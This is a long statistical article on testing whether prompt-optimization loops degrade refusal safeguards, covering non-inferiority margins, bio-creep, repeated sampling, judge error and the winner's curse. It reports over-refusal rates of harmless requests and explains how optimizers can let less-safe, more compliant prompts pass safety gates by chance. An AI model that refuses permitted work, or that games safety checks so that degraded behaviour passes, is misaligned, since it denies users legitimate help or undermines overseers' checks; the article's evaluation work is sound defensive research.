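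The attack items in the pooled test also included prompt injections, on which the new version did better, and those gains offset some of the losses. For the 75 harmful requests alone, the totals imply either seven losses and no gains (two-sided p = 0.016) or eight losses and one gain (p = 0.039). Choosing a category after seeing the results exaggerates the evidence, but an operator who cares about harmful requests can choose that category in advance.

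In *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) examined a published claim that OpenAI's o1 beat earlier models both at refusing harmful requests and at answering harmless ones. They estimated the counts for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from a chart. On the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT, o1 responded correctly to 274 and Claude to 247, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). On the 250 harmless prompts in XSTest, the counts were 232 and 222, a difference that was not significant (p ≈ 0.12). The two public benchmarks therefore supported only the part of the claim about harmful requests, though Beyer and colleagues accept both parts because of larger internal tests.

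Their calculation treats the two models' results as independent, although both models answered the same prompts. On XSTest, o1 made 18 errors and Claude made 28, but whether that difference is significant depends on how many errors they shared, which the totals don't show. If Claude also made every one of o1's errors, the models differ on only ten prompts, all in o1's favour, and the two-sided p-value is 0.002. If they shared no errors, it is about 0.18.

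On the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, an automatic judge scored Claude 11 points too low and o1 4.5 points too low, which made the difference between them look significant. When people labelled the responses instead, o1 scored 92% and Claude 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38). Testing more requests with the automatic judge would have made the mistaken difference look more certain.

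*Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing, warns against comparing a result with the minimum detectable effect after the test, since this only restates the p-value. An operator should calculate power before running the check and use a confidence interval for the drop afterwards.

### The non-inferiority test

A gate can use that interval to test for non-inferiority. The operator chooses a non-inferiority margin m, the largest drop in the refusal rate they will tolerate. Under the strict default, the null hypothesis is a drop of m or more, so the candidate passes only if a one-sided 95% upper limit for the drop is below m.

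In the running example, an incumbent at 1% and a degraded candidate at 3% correspond to a margin of 2 points. Suppose both prompts face the same 600 requests (the counts are invented). Both refuse 589, neither refuses 3, the candidate loses 5 refusals and it gains 3. The measured drop is 2/600, or 0.33 points. Its standard error is

√[b + c − (b − c)²/n] / n = √[8 − 4/600] / 600 = 0.47 points.

The upper limit is 0.33 + 1.645 × 0.47, or 1.1 points, so the candidate passes at a margin of 2 points and fails at a margin of 1.

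This simple formula has the same weakness as the normal interval for a single rate. If the prompts agree on every request, the candidate passes even with only ten requests. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used Tango's method, which calculates the standard error under each possible drop. It gives an upper limit of 1.3 points for the example above. With no disagreements, the limit is 5.1 points for 50 requests, and ruling out a 2-point drop takes 133 requests.

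Requests on which the prompts agree therefore affect the measured drop and its upper limit, though McNemar's test doesn't use them. Five losses and three gains give a McNemar p-value of 36% whether the list has 600 requests or 60. But on 60 requests, the measured drop is 3.3 points and even the simple upper limit is 11 points.

For planning, *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) gives the formula n = (z_α + z_β)²ψ/m² for two systems that are truly equal. Power now means the chance that an acceptable candidate passes. If both prompts fail independently on 1% of requests, ψ is 1.98%, and a 2-point margin needs 307 requests for 80% power. That is optimistic for rare failures. Under Tango's method, the number is about 400. (The paper applies the formula to a two-sided claim, that a compressed model is neither better nor worse than the original by more than the margin. For that claim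 the same number of items gives only 60% power, because the result can miss on either side.)

A candidate that is slightly worse than the current prompt but within the margin is less likely to pass. A candidate with a true failure rate of 2% is acceptable under a 2-point margin, but the check needs more than 1,800 requests to give it an 80% chance of passing. With 400 requests, it passes about one time in four.

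Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran such a test on their own remedy, which uses all the experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the response. The margin was a 3-point rise in harmful responses, measured on 889 held-out requests. Harmful responses rose by 0.6, 0.8 and 2.6 points on the three affected models. The first two models passed, but the third, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, did not, because with 889 requests the interval around its measured rise extends well above 3 points. A rule that compared only the measured rise with the margin would have passed all three.

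### Choosing the margin

Statistics can't determine the margin, because the margin expresses how much extra harm someone is willing to accept. In the SafeStart evaluation, the three affected models already gave harmful responses to between 24% and 47% of requests under the same template, so an increase of 3 points was relatively modest. For a current prompt that fails on 1% of requests, a 3-point margin would allow four times as many failures.

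Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, suggest that the margin could depend on the reference model's accuracy. An operator could follow this by fixing a ratio, such as no more than one and a half times the incumbent's failures, but this requires many requests when failures are rare. At a 1% failure rate, the margin is half a percentage point, and the planning formula gives about 4,900 requests even if the candidate is exactly as safe as the incumbent.

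Setting the margin to zero is still a choice, because a non-inferiority test would then require evidence that each candidate refuses more often than the incumbent. Khan and colleagues' gate instead allowed no rise in the measured number of unsafe responses, and it rejected one redesign because the count on one model went from 2 to 3. On 290 fresh items, that redesign later had the lowest unsafe rate of any version on GPT-5.3-Codex. The team says that one run is not enough to show that the rejection was wrong, but a single response is a poor basis for either accepting or rejecting a candidate.

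Whoever sets the margin should do so before seeing results, and preferably should not be someone hoping for a higher task score. Feng and colleagues wrote about medical software, where a manufacturer can profit from updates that don't help patients, and a regulator approves the rules for accepting updates. A prompt loop rarely has an outside regulator, but its operator can write down the margin and the analysis in advance. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues did this for the 889 requests, fixing the analysis on 28 October 2026 before generating any responses. For their main experiments, they disclose that they fixed the margin after the first two models had run.

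### Small accepted drops add up

A margin limits how far the refusal rate can fall in one replacement, but these drops can add up. A candidate that passes becomes the current prompt, and the next candidate may be another 2 points worse. Ten such replacements could take the refusal rate from 99% to 79% with every comparison inside the margin.

The test accepts candidates right at the margin at most about 5% of the time, but smaller drops are a greater danger because they pass more often. With 400 requests, a candidate with a 2% failure rate, against 1% for the current prompt, passes about a quarter of the time. An optimizer that keeps proposing such candidates therefore needs about four attempts on average to lose the first point.

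Drug researchers call this gradual decline bio-creep. Feng and colleagues simulated it for a diagnostic program with two measures of accuracy: the share of sick patients it detects and the share of healthy ones it clears. The margin was 5 points on each. Every new version was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one version to the next. Each update looked like an acceptable trade, but every two updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. A policy that compared each version only with the latest approved one let both measures fall well below their starting values.

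Comparing every version with the original instead limits the total decline, but it can lose later improvements. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for fifteen rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. The policy of comparing with the original approved good and bad versions almost indiscriminately, because nearly all of them were still better than the original. Feng and colleagues recommend requiring a new version to be acceptable against every previously approved version, testing from the oldest to the newest. In their simulations, this controlled the decline and still allowed useful updates.

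For refusals, the original prompt will often be a good enough reference. The operator usually wants to keep an existing safeguard while improving something else, and has less need to preserve each gain in refusals. They can run the original prompt once on a long list of harmful requests, save the results, and test every later candidate against them with the same 2-point margin. The total tolerated drop then stays at 2 points, even after ten replacements.

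## What counts as one observation: prompts, repeated samples and run-to-run noise

The sample sizes so far count separate requests, each run once under each prompt. Few operators have 600 separate harmful requests, so they may run a smaller set several times instead. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can refuse a request on one run and answer it on the next. Running 50 requests four times each gives 200 results, but these carry less information than results from 200 separate requests, and sometimes no more than running each of the 50 once.

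### Two kinds of chance

Under a given prompt, each request i has its own probability pᵢ of producing a failure. The failure rate p is the average of pᵢ over all requests of the relevant kind. A measured rate can miss p because the 50 requests happen to be easier or harder than usual, or because the model happens to refuse more or less often on this run. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these contributions data variance and prediction variance. With n requests sampled m times each, the variance of the measured rate is

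(V_between + V_within/m) / n.

V_between is the variance of pᵢ across requests, and V_within is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). Adding repeats shrinks only the V_within/m term, while adding requests shrinks the whole expression.

The share of the variance that comes from differences between requests is the intra-cluster correlation, ρ = V_between / (V_between + V_within). In terms of ρ, the variance of the measured rate is

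[p(1 − p) / nm] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The first factor is what nm independent results would give. The second is the design effect, the price of reusing requests. Dividing by it gives the effective sample size:

n_eff = nm / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The 200 results count as only 50 independent observations if each request gets the same result every time (ρ = 1), and as the full 200 if all requests have the same chance of failing (ρ = 0). *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives an intermediate example in which pᵢ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, which makes ρ one third. Sampling 50 requests four times each then gives the equivalent of 100 independent observations, and no number of repeats can raise that above 150. The paper warns against computing a standard error from all the answers pooled together. The standard error should instead be computed from the 50 per-request averages.

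The refuse-everything gate's results depend heavily on the pattern of failures. The table shows how often a degraded candidate with a 3% failure rate passes the gate.

| Pattern of failures | 50 requests, once | 50 requests, 4 times | 100 requests, twice | 200 requests, once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% of requests always fail | 22% | 22% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| 6% of requests fail half the time | 22% | 5.5% | 1.0% | 0.2% |
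| Every request fails 3% of the time | 22% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Repeating requests adds no information when the same few requests always fail. When the model refuses some requests only half the time, four samples per request catch most of the degraded candidates that one sample would miss, but using the same number of runs on new requests catches far more. A repeat is never more useful than a new request here, and it is equally useful only when all requests are equally likely to be refused.

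Repeating requests can also increase false rejections, as using a longer list does. An acceptable candidate with a 1% chance of failing on each run has about an 87% chance of failing at least once in 200 runs.

### When repeats are worth running

For a fixed total of T responses, with m per request, the variance is (m × V_between + V_within)/T, which is smallest when m = 1. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this result for a different statistic, under the stated condition that new prompts are available at no extra cost.

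Someone has to write and vet each harmful request, so a new request can cost more than another run of an existing one. If a new request costs as much as c runs, the best number of samples per request is about √(c × V_within/V_between). For the pattern in which 6% of requests fail half the time, that is roughly three samples per request when a new request costs ten runs. But a prompt loop reuses the same requests on every candidate. With 100 candidates, the cost of writing a request falls to a tenth of a run per candidate, so one sample per request is best again.

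Repeated samples help more in paired comparisons, because much of the variation in difficulty between requests affects both prompts and cancels out. Suppose the incumbent prompt fails half the time on 2% of requests, and the candidate fails half the time on those and on another 4%. Taking four samples per request instead of one cuts the variance of the measured difference between the two prompts by 51%, but cuts the variance of the candidate's own failure rate by only 39%.

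Repeated samples are also the only way to learn which requests the model will sometimes comply with. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, ran 5,694 requests from a public safety test five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run. For the model Qwen 2.5 7B, the share of unsafe responses hardly changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%, but the number of requests with at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. The longer run added almost nothing to the estimate of the failure rate, but it was very useful for finding requests that can fail. Those requests matter because a user who gets a refusal can ask again.

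*AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes sampling every question a few times, then dividing the remaining runs in proportion to each question's standard deviation. When applied to refusals, this method can miss requests that fail only occasionally, because a request with no failures in the first round has a measured standard deviation of zero and gets no more runs. Of the 4,923 requests that Qwen handled safely five times out of five, 790 failed at least once in the 150 runs.

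Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model to predict, from the text of the requests, which clean ones to examine further. The tenth it ranked highest contained a quarter of the hidden failures. Choosing the requests most similar to known failures did nearly as well.

### Requests that resemble one another

Different requests can also be partial repeats if they share a template and tend to fail together. The same formulas apply, with m now the number of requests per template.

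For a modest ρ of 0.1, Kaur gives a design effect of 1.9 with ten requests per template and 3.4 with 25. A design effect of 3.4 reduces the effective sample size to about 29% of the nominal one. Larger effects occur in ordinary benchmarks. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* found that accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage.

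For a refusal check, 50 requests from five templates would have an effective sample size of about 26 at ρ = 0.1. This figure is correct for variances but only a rough guide to the chance of seeing zero failures. A beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from template to template, gives a degraded candidate in the running example a 35% chance of passing, against 22% for independent requests. Putting 26 into the zero-failure formula gives 45%, which is too high. Kaur advises reporting the Clopper–Pearson bound on the actual number of requests, alongside a second bound from a model that includes the clustering.

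With only five templates, though, ρ is hard to estimate. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that the usual clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. Bowyer and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about small evaluations, and fit a beta-binomial model instead. If all the fraud requests come from one template, no analysis can show how another fraud template would have performed, so it is better to write the requests from many sources.

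### Counting requests or counting responses

Even a published figure can mix the two units. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur examines, reports a test on 328 held-out harmful prompts. In four cases, the model gave a response that scored as more harmful than a standard refusal. Reading this as 4 out of 328 gives a rate of 1.2%, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%.

But the four are prompts, and Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640 scored responses. Users' exposure depends on how many responses were harmful, which the card does not give. If a flagged prompt is one with at least one harmful response out of five, the number could be from 4 to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of responses. According to the card, one of the four prompts succeeded in about half of its samples.

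A prompt loop can avoid this by saving every response with its request. The operator can then compute either rate and estimate ρ.

### A ten-point fall that did not last

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-8B for three rounds on its own solutions to maths problems, then tested whether it refused less often. One method, STaR, kept the solutions that reached the known correct answer. Another kept those that agreed with the majority of the model's attempts. Both methods change the model's weights rather than its prompt, but the measurement problem also applies to prompt optimization loops, because they too compare refusals on a short list of requests before and after a change.

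In a first probe of 10 requests, the refusal rate fell by 10 points under STaR, which is a difference of one request. The drop agreed with published reports that self-training erodes safety, but the rate moved up and down between rounds instead of falling steadily.

The team then wrote 50 mild requests in nine categories, including fraud, violence and self-harm, and sampled each one four times at every stage of training. A response counted as a refusal if a typical refusal phrase appeared in its first 400 characters. (This would count a polite deflection without such a phrase as compliance, and the team did not check how often that happened.)

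Treating the 200 responses as independent gave standard errors of 3.2 to 3.5 points, while averaging by request first gave 4.4 to 5.7 points. The design effect was between 1.8 and 2.8, so the 200 responses were equivalent to 71 to 111 independent ones. The smallest change the probe could detect with 80% power was about 11 points, slightly more than the fall it was meant to confirm.

Xu and colleagues ran this larger probe three times on the same saved models. The changes in refusal rate, in percentage points, were:

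| Training method | First run | Second run | Third run |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | −5.0 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| Majority vote | −1.5 | −11.5 | −0.5 |

The original fall in refusal rate under STaR did not replicate. Under majority voting, the second run showed a statistically significant drop, with a 95% interval from 3.4 to 19.6 points, but the runs before and after it showed almost no change. A team that had done only the second run could have published a finding that safety had declined.

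Xu and colleagues don't conclude whether self-training weakens refusals, but they report that any change is smaller than about 11 points. That claim is a little too strong, because 11 points is the minimum detectable change rather than a confidence limit, and the interval from the second run extends well past it. They are right, however, that the data are consistent with both no effect and one large enough to matter.

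They also conclude that a better probe needs more requests, not more samples per request. For a claim about harmful requests in general, that follows from the variance formula. More samples per request would still have made the three runs agree better, since all three used the same requests and models and could differ only through randomness in the responses. But close agreement on 50 requests would be weak evidence about results on another 50. If the variance per request stayed the same, detecting a 5-point drop would take about 240 requests, and a 2-point drop about 1,500.

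### Seeds, temperature and majority votes

The randomness of a response depends on the temperature, which sets how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one, and the seed, which fixes the sequence of random numbers. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) tested four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful requests, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Across the 20 settings, between 18% and 28% of requests received more than one label, depending on the model.

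Larsen compared single responses from one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, with the majority label for the same request, and they agreed 92.5% of the time. With the temperature fixed and the majority taken over five seeds, agreement was 98.7% at temperature zero and 90.3% at temperature one. Larsen recommends at least three samples per request, and voting for high-stakes decisions.

Those figures describe how well one response predicts what the model usually does with a request, and do not mean that a failure rate based on single responses is off by 7.5%. One response per request gives an unbiased estimate of the share of responses that fail, because chance failures and chance refusals balance on average. A majority vote over several responses is biased. Suppose 6% of requests fail 40% of the time and the rest never fail. The true failure rate is 2.4%, but with enough samples the majority label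 for every request is a refusal, so the measured rate is zero. An operator who takes three samples per request should therefore average them instead of using the majority label.

Lowering the temperature can hide the same failures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* advises against doing it merely to reduce noise, because it can shift the average score and increase the differences between questions. If a model's first word decided whether it refused, a prompt that it answered 40% of the time at a normal temperature would always be refused at temperature zero. The check would pass, but users at the normal temperature would still get answers. The check should run at the application's temperature.

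Instability also depends heavily on the subject of the request. In Larsen's data for Llama, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 responses shared a label, while none of the 15 self-harm requests were. A value of ρ estimated on one category may therefore be badly wrong for another.

### Temperature zero still varies

Larsen found that between 5% and 12% of requests changed label across seeds even at temperature zero, where the seed should make no difference. The main reason is that servers process requests from many users in batches, and the size of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This changes the rounding. Occasionally the rounding changes which word is most likely, and the rest of the response changes with it.

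*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) cites a measurement by He and Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different texts, all identical for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the runs used software whose arithmetic does not depend on how requests are batched, all 1,000 texts were identical.

Most of these differences don't change whether the model refuses. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, reran refusal tests on four models at temperature zero. Only 12% to 58% of the responses repeated exactly, but 1.0% to 4.3% of the refusal labels changed. Changes to and from refusal nearly cancelled out, much as they did in the SafeStart reruns.

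Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, suggests that the true effect of batching may be smaller still. Automatic scoring found 63 cases in which a different batch setting seemed to change the outcome, but manual review found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour, about 0.16% of the full test. Most of the others were scoring mistakes, such as counting a reworded refusal as a change. On 55 selected cases, software that removes the batch effect reduced changed labels from 22 to zero.

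These rates are small, but they matter to a gate that rejects a candidate on one failure. If 1% to 4% of labels change between runs, a 50-request check will average between 0.5 and 2 changed labels even when the prompt stays the same, and whether a candidate passes can depend on how busy the server was. Operators can measure this noise on their own system by running the incumbent prompt twice on the same list.

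### When the detector is wrong

All the calculations so far assume that the detector labels every response correctly. Let s be the share of real failures that it catches and f the share of refusals that it wrongly labels as failures. The check then measures

q = s × p + f × (1 − p)

in place of the true failure rate p.

When failures are rare, almost every response is a refusal, so even a small f can produce most of the measured failures. If a detector catches every failure but mislabels 2% of refusals as failures, an acceptable candidate with a true failure rate of 1% has an average measured rate of 2.98%, practically the same as a degraded candidate under a perfect detector. About two thirds of the acceptable candidate's measured failures are false.

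This detector severely reduces power. The earlier gate, which used 303 requests and allowed four failures, accepted such a candidate 81% of the time, but with this detector it does so about 5% of the time.

The false labels affect a comparison with the incumbent less, because they raise both rates. The expected difference between 1% and 3% shrinks only from 2 points to 1.96, but the extra noise roughly doubles the requests needed per prompt, from 603 to about 1,220. If the detector also catches only 76% of real failures, as Broadwater and Broadwater's judge did against a human reader, the number rises to about 1,890.

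An f of 2% is plausible. Larsen had two judge models label the same responses. Of the responses that one judge labeled as refusals, the other labeled 3.1% as full compliance.

A longer list of requests does not remove this error. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows that noise from the choice of items and from reruns shrinks as data accumulate, but the effect of the scoring method does not. Reading the flagged responses helps more. An acceptable candidate would have about nine flagged responses in 303 requests, and in a few minutes a person can discard the roughly six that are really refusals. Finding failures that the detector missed also requires reading a sample of the other 294 responses.

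## How choosing among many candidates favours lucky passes

The error rates so far are for a check on one candidate. A search repeats the check on every prompt the optimizer writes, then picks the final prompt from those that pass, including any degraded ones.

In the running example, 100 candidates are tested against the gate that requires 50 refusals out of 50. Each of the 20 degraded candidates has a 21.8% chance of passing, so on average about 4.4 pass, along with about 48 of the 80 acceptable candidates. Degraded prompts therefore make up about 8% of the candidates that pass.

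If the candidates pass or fail independently, the chance that at least one degraded prompt passes is

1 − (1 − 0.218)²⁰ = 99.3%.

A shorter search is less likely to pass a degraded candidate. The chance that at least one passes is 39% with 10 candidates, two of them degraded, and 77% with 30 candidates, six of them degraded. But degraded candidates make up about 8% of those that pass regardless of search length, so if the operator picked one of these at random, trying more candidates would not increase the risk.

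The 99.3% figure assumes that candidates pass or fail independently, which is doubtful when every candidate is tested on the same 50 requests. Suppose all 20 degraded prompts contain the line "always give a complete answer" and fail on exactly the same kinds of request. Either the list includes such a request and the gate rejects all 20, or it includes none and all 20 pass. The average number of false passes is still 4.4, but the chance of at least one falls to 22%. In the searches where the degraded prompts pass, they make up about 29% of the passers. Real candidates will fall between full independence and identical failures.

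### When degraded prompts score better on the task

Among the prompts that pass the refusal-rate check, a loop picks the one with the best task score rather than a random one. A prompt that makes the model more compliant may well score better, so the chosen prompt could be considerably more likely to have passed by luck than a randomly chosen one.

Suppose that measured task scores follow a normal curve with the same spread in both groups, but that degraded candidates score higher on average. The loop returns the highest-scoring candidate that refused all 50 requests. Numerical integration gives the chance that this winner is degraded:

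| Average task advantage of degraded candidates | Winner is degraded |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 21% |
| 1 standard deviation | 40% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 63% |
| 2 standard deviations | 80% |

The check still helps here. With an advantage of one standard deviation and no refusal check, the winner would be degraded 74% of the time. The longer check described earlier, with 303 requests and up to four failures allowed, would reduce that to about 10%.

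A longer search now also makes a degraded winner more likely. With the same advantage of one standard deviation and the 50-request check, the winner is degraded 19% of the time in a search of 10 candidates, 40% in a search of 100 and about 60% in a search of 1,000. Longer searches tend to produce winners with higher scores, and degraded candidates are overrepresented among high scores. A given degraded candidate is 1.6 times as likely as a given acceptable one to score one standard deviation above the acceptable group's average, and 12 times as likely to score three standard deviations above it.

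More accurate task scores can also make the result less safe. If degraded prompts have a real advantage of 3 points and measured scores have a standard deviation of 6 points, the advantage is half a standard deviation and the risk is 21%. If the operator then enlarges the task set until the standard deviation is 3 points, the risk rises to 40%, because the optimizer gets better at finding the prompts that really do score higher. An operator who adds task items should therefore consider adding harmful requests too.

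These figures are the same whether the loop checks all 100 candidates first or works down the ranking until one passes, because both procedures return the same prompt. Ranking by task score already selects among all 100 candidates, so an operator who ran the refusal check on only two or three finalists may underestimate the amount of multiple testing.

### The winner's curse

The selection discussed so far is based on task scores. Refusal results can also look better than they should, because the loop keeps only prompts that did well on the refusal check.

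Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026) explain the general problem in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, which is written for researchers who use prompts to label texts. Equally good prompts will score slightly differently on a limited set of examples, so a researcher who picks the top scorer tends to pick a prompt that suited those particular examples. Fang and colleagues point out that comparing alternatives on the same data is enough to cause this, even without any model training.

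The size of the effect depends on how noisy the scores are and how many there are. If K candidates have the same true score and independent normal errors with standard deviation σ, the best measured score exceeds the true one by σκ_K on average, where

κ_K = ∫ x K φ(x) Φ(x)ᴷ⁻¹ dx.

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal curve. The value of κ_K is 1.03 for four candidates, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. A common approximation, √(2 ln K), is much too high for small searches, giving 1.67 for four candidates.

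Suppose 16 prompts each have a true accuracy of 80%, and the optimizer scores each one on a separate set of 16 items. The standard deviation of each score is 10 points, so the formula puts the top-scoring prompt about 18 points above its true accuracy. The exact binomial answer is 15.5 points, because no score can exceed 100%. With 256 items per prompt, the standard deviation is 2.5 points and the excess is about 4 points.

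The winner's curse grows slowly with the number of candidates. Going from 16 candidates to 100 raises κ_K by about 40%, while cutting the number of items from 256 to 16 quadruples σ.

### Shared and separate errors

Real candidates are rarely equally good, and an optimizer usually scores them all on the same items. Hu and Tang account for both with a model in which a candidate's measured gain over the incumbent is its true gain plus two errors.

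The shared error is the same for every candidate in a turn. If the incumbent happened to do badly on this set of items, every candidate's gain will look larger than it is. This can't change which candidate ranks first, but it can push all of them over the acceptance threshold. The separate error differs between candidates, because each may suit these items better or worse than its rivals do, and it can change the ranking. In the runs Hu and Tang used to test the model, the separate error made up 44% to 60% of the noise variance.

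Let s be the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains and e the standard deviation of their separate errors. The share of the spread in measured gains that reflects real differences is

h² = s² / (s² + e²).

The expected true lead of the winner over the average candidate is h² times its measured lead. This is the shrinkage formula. The winner's gain over the incumbent is then overstated by

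(1 − h²) × √(s² + e²) × κ_K + the average shared error.

On fresh items, the shared error averages zero.

Suppose the true gains of four candidates have a standard deviation of 5 points and their separate errors have a standard deviation of 10. Then h² is 0.2. The winner's measured lead over the average candidate is 11.5 points, but its true lead is only 2.3, so its score is 9.2 points too high.

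Hu and Tang tested this on loops in which Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. They also scored each candidate on 600 held-out items. With 16 selection items, the winner's true lead was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and selection sets of 8 to 256 items, the formula's predicted ratio of true to measured lead was off by 0.064 on average. Replacing the normal curve with the actual distribution of gains reduced the error to 0.034. The normal version overestimates how much of the measured lead is real when a few rewrites are disastrous.

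A loop can suffer from the winner's curse even if it considers one candidate at a time. Suppose a candidate is worse than the incumbent by one standard deviation of the noise. Its measured gain is correct on average, but if the loop accepts it only when that gain is positive, the gains measured in accepted cases are too high by about 1.5 standard deviations. Most proposals in these experiments were worse than the incumbent. After the first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent.

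### How large the inflation is in practice

Hu and Tang then ran a pre-registered study. The loops generated four candidates per turn for 20 turns and used the same selection set throughout. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K).

When the selection set had 16 items, the final prompt scored 13 to 20 points higher on it than on the held-out items. With a selection set of 256, the gap was only 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, the loops with 16 items raised their selection scores by 12.5 points but ended 0.6 points below the starting instruction on held-out items. That loss was not significant, but the reported gain was clearly false. Stricter acceptance rules did not beat the simple comparison over whole runs.

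The inflation also grew as the loops went on. With 16 items, it averaged 7.6 points over the first three turns and 13.6 points over the last ten, after subtracting the starting instruction's offset.

The same thing happened in GEPA and MIPROv2. The table shows average gains over the starting program, in percentage points, on the validation set and on the 600 held-out items. GEPA had a budget of 2,250 scored runs and MIPROv2 had 24 trials.

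| | 16 validation items: reported gain | 16 items: held-out gain | 256 validation items: reported gain | 256 items: held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

In GEPA's case, the small validation set hurt the report much more than the prompt. The returned programs were about as good as those chosen with 256 items, because the cheaper scoring allowed ten times as many candidates. An operator who only wants a better prompt may accept that trade. Someone who reads the 45-point gain as a measurement would be badly misled. (Published GEPA results use separate test sets, so this inflation doesn't apply to them.)

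The formula predicts the pattern of overstatement better than its size. Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction, partly because every program in the pool had already passed an earlier selection on the same items. For MIPROv2 on TREC with 16 items, the formula predicted an overstatement of 9.0 points, but the actual overstatement was 5.5. With so few items, several candidates can tie for the top score, and a normal curve doesn't describe ties.

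### What carries over to refusal rates near 100%

Those figures are for task accuracy, and an operator should not expect a refusal rate to be 13 to 20 points too high. If a prompt's true refusal rate is 97%, its measured rate can be at most 3 points too high. The GEPA runs on GSM8K show a similar limit, because the model already answered about 95% of the problems correctly. Selecting with 16 validation items inflated the returned program's score by only 3.6 points there, compared with 14.1 on TREC and 24.6 on Banking77 at the same budget.

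In the running example, every prompt that passes has a measured failure rate of zero, but their true failure rate averages about 1.2%. If degraded prompts have a task advantage of one standard deviation, the final winner's true failure rate averages 1.8%. The check's errors are small in percentage points but large relative to the true rates.

The normal formula is a poor guide here because once one candidate has refused all 50 requests, more candidates can only tie the best score. In the running example, about 53 of the 100 candidates share a perfect score, so the loop needs another way to choose among them. Such ties occurred in some of MIPROv2's 16-item runs, where six to nine candidates shared the best validation score and MIPROv2 kept the first one. A loop with a separate refusal gate will normally break ties by task score, which lets the advantage of degraded prompts affect the choice.

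The general bias carries over even to fairly long lists. The 303-request check lets through only 5% of degraded candidates, but the ones that pass average about 3.5 failures, a measured rate of 1.2%, so they look almost exactly like acceptable prompts. Using a longer list makes such cases rarer but doesn't make them easier to recognize.

Once a prompt that passed by luck becomes the incumbent, retesting it on the same list won't reveal the problem if the list contains no request that it fails on.

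### A search that selected on refusals

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026) used refusals as a selection score in a large search at Google, described in *The Safety Operator*. They looked for text to add to a one-sentence safety instruction for Gemma 3 1B, a small language model, so that it would comply with fewer harmful requests and refuse fewer harmless ones. A separate language model labelled each response as allowed or blocked, so their attack success rate is defined much like the failure rate used here.

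The team started with JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests, each paired with a similar harmless one. They used a language model to write 200 more pairs, then divided the 300 pairs into three equal splits. They used the first split to guide the search, the evaluation split to choose among the results, and the test split for the final measurement. To keep the splits comparable, they balanced them by category of harm and by how often the model failed on each request. With the original instruction, the failure rate was 15.6% on the evaluation split and 13.8% on the test split, and the model needlessly refused 18.8% and 19.6% of the harmless requests, respectively.

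One search method, which kept the added text roughly readable, produced 747 versions. The team ran each version once on the 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests in the evaluation split, and 65 versions appeared to improve both measures. The team then ran those 65 on the test split, with five responses per request, and only 31 (48%) improved both measures again.

To pass the test, a version only needed lower averages than the original on both measures. If the two measures had independent errors, a version no different from the original would pass about a quarter of the time. Of the 65 versions, 31 (48%) passed, which suggests that the search found some real improvements. The comparison is rough, though, because some of the versions came from the same run only a few steps apart, and all of them share whatever luck the original instruction had on the test split. Only three of the 31 showed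 a statistically significant improvement on either measure, and none did on both. The significance tests cover only the randomness of the responses and treat the 100 requests as fixed.

A version could fail the test by causing more needless refusals, so the other 34 versions didn't necessarily make the model less safe. The one near miss the paper lists reduced harmful compliance by 1.7 points and raised needless refusals by 0.04 points.

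The 48% rate is not typical of such searches. Two other methods in the same experiment each produced 11 apparent improvements, 10 of which passed the test. One adjusts the numerical representation of the instruction directly, and the other adds text that need not be readable.

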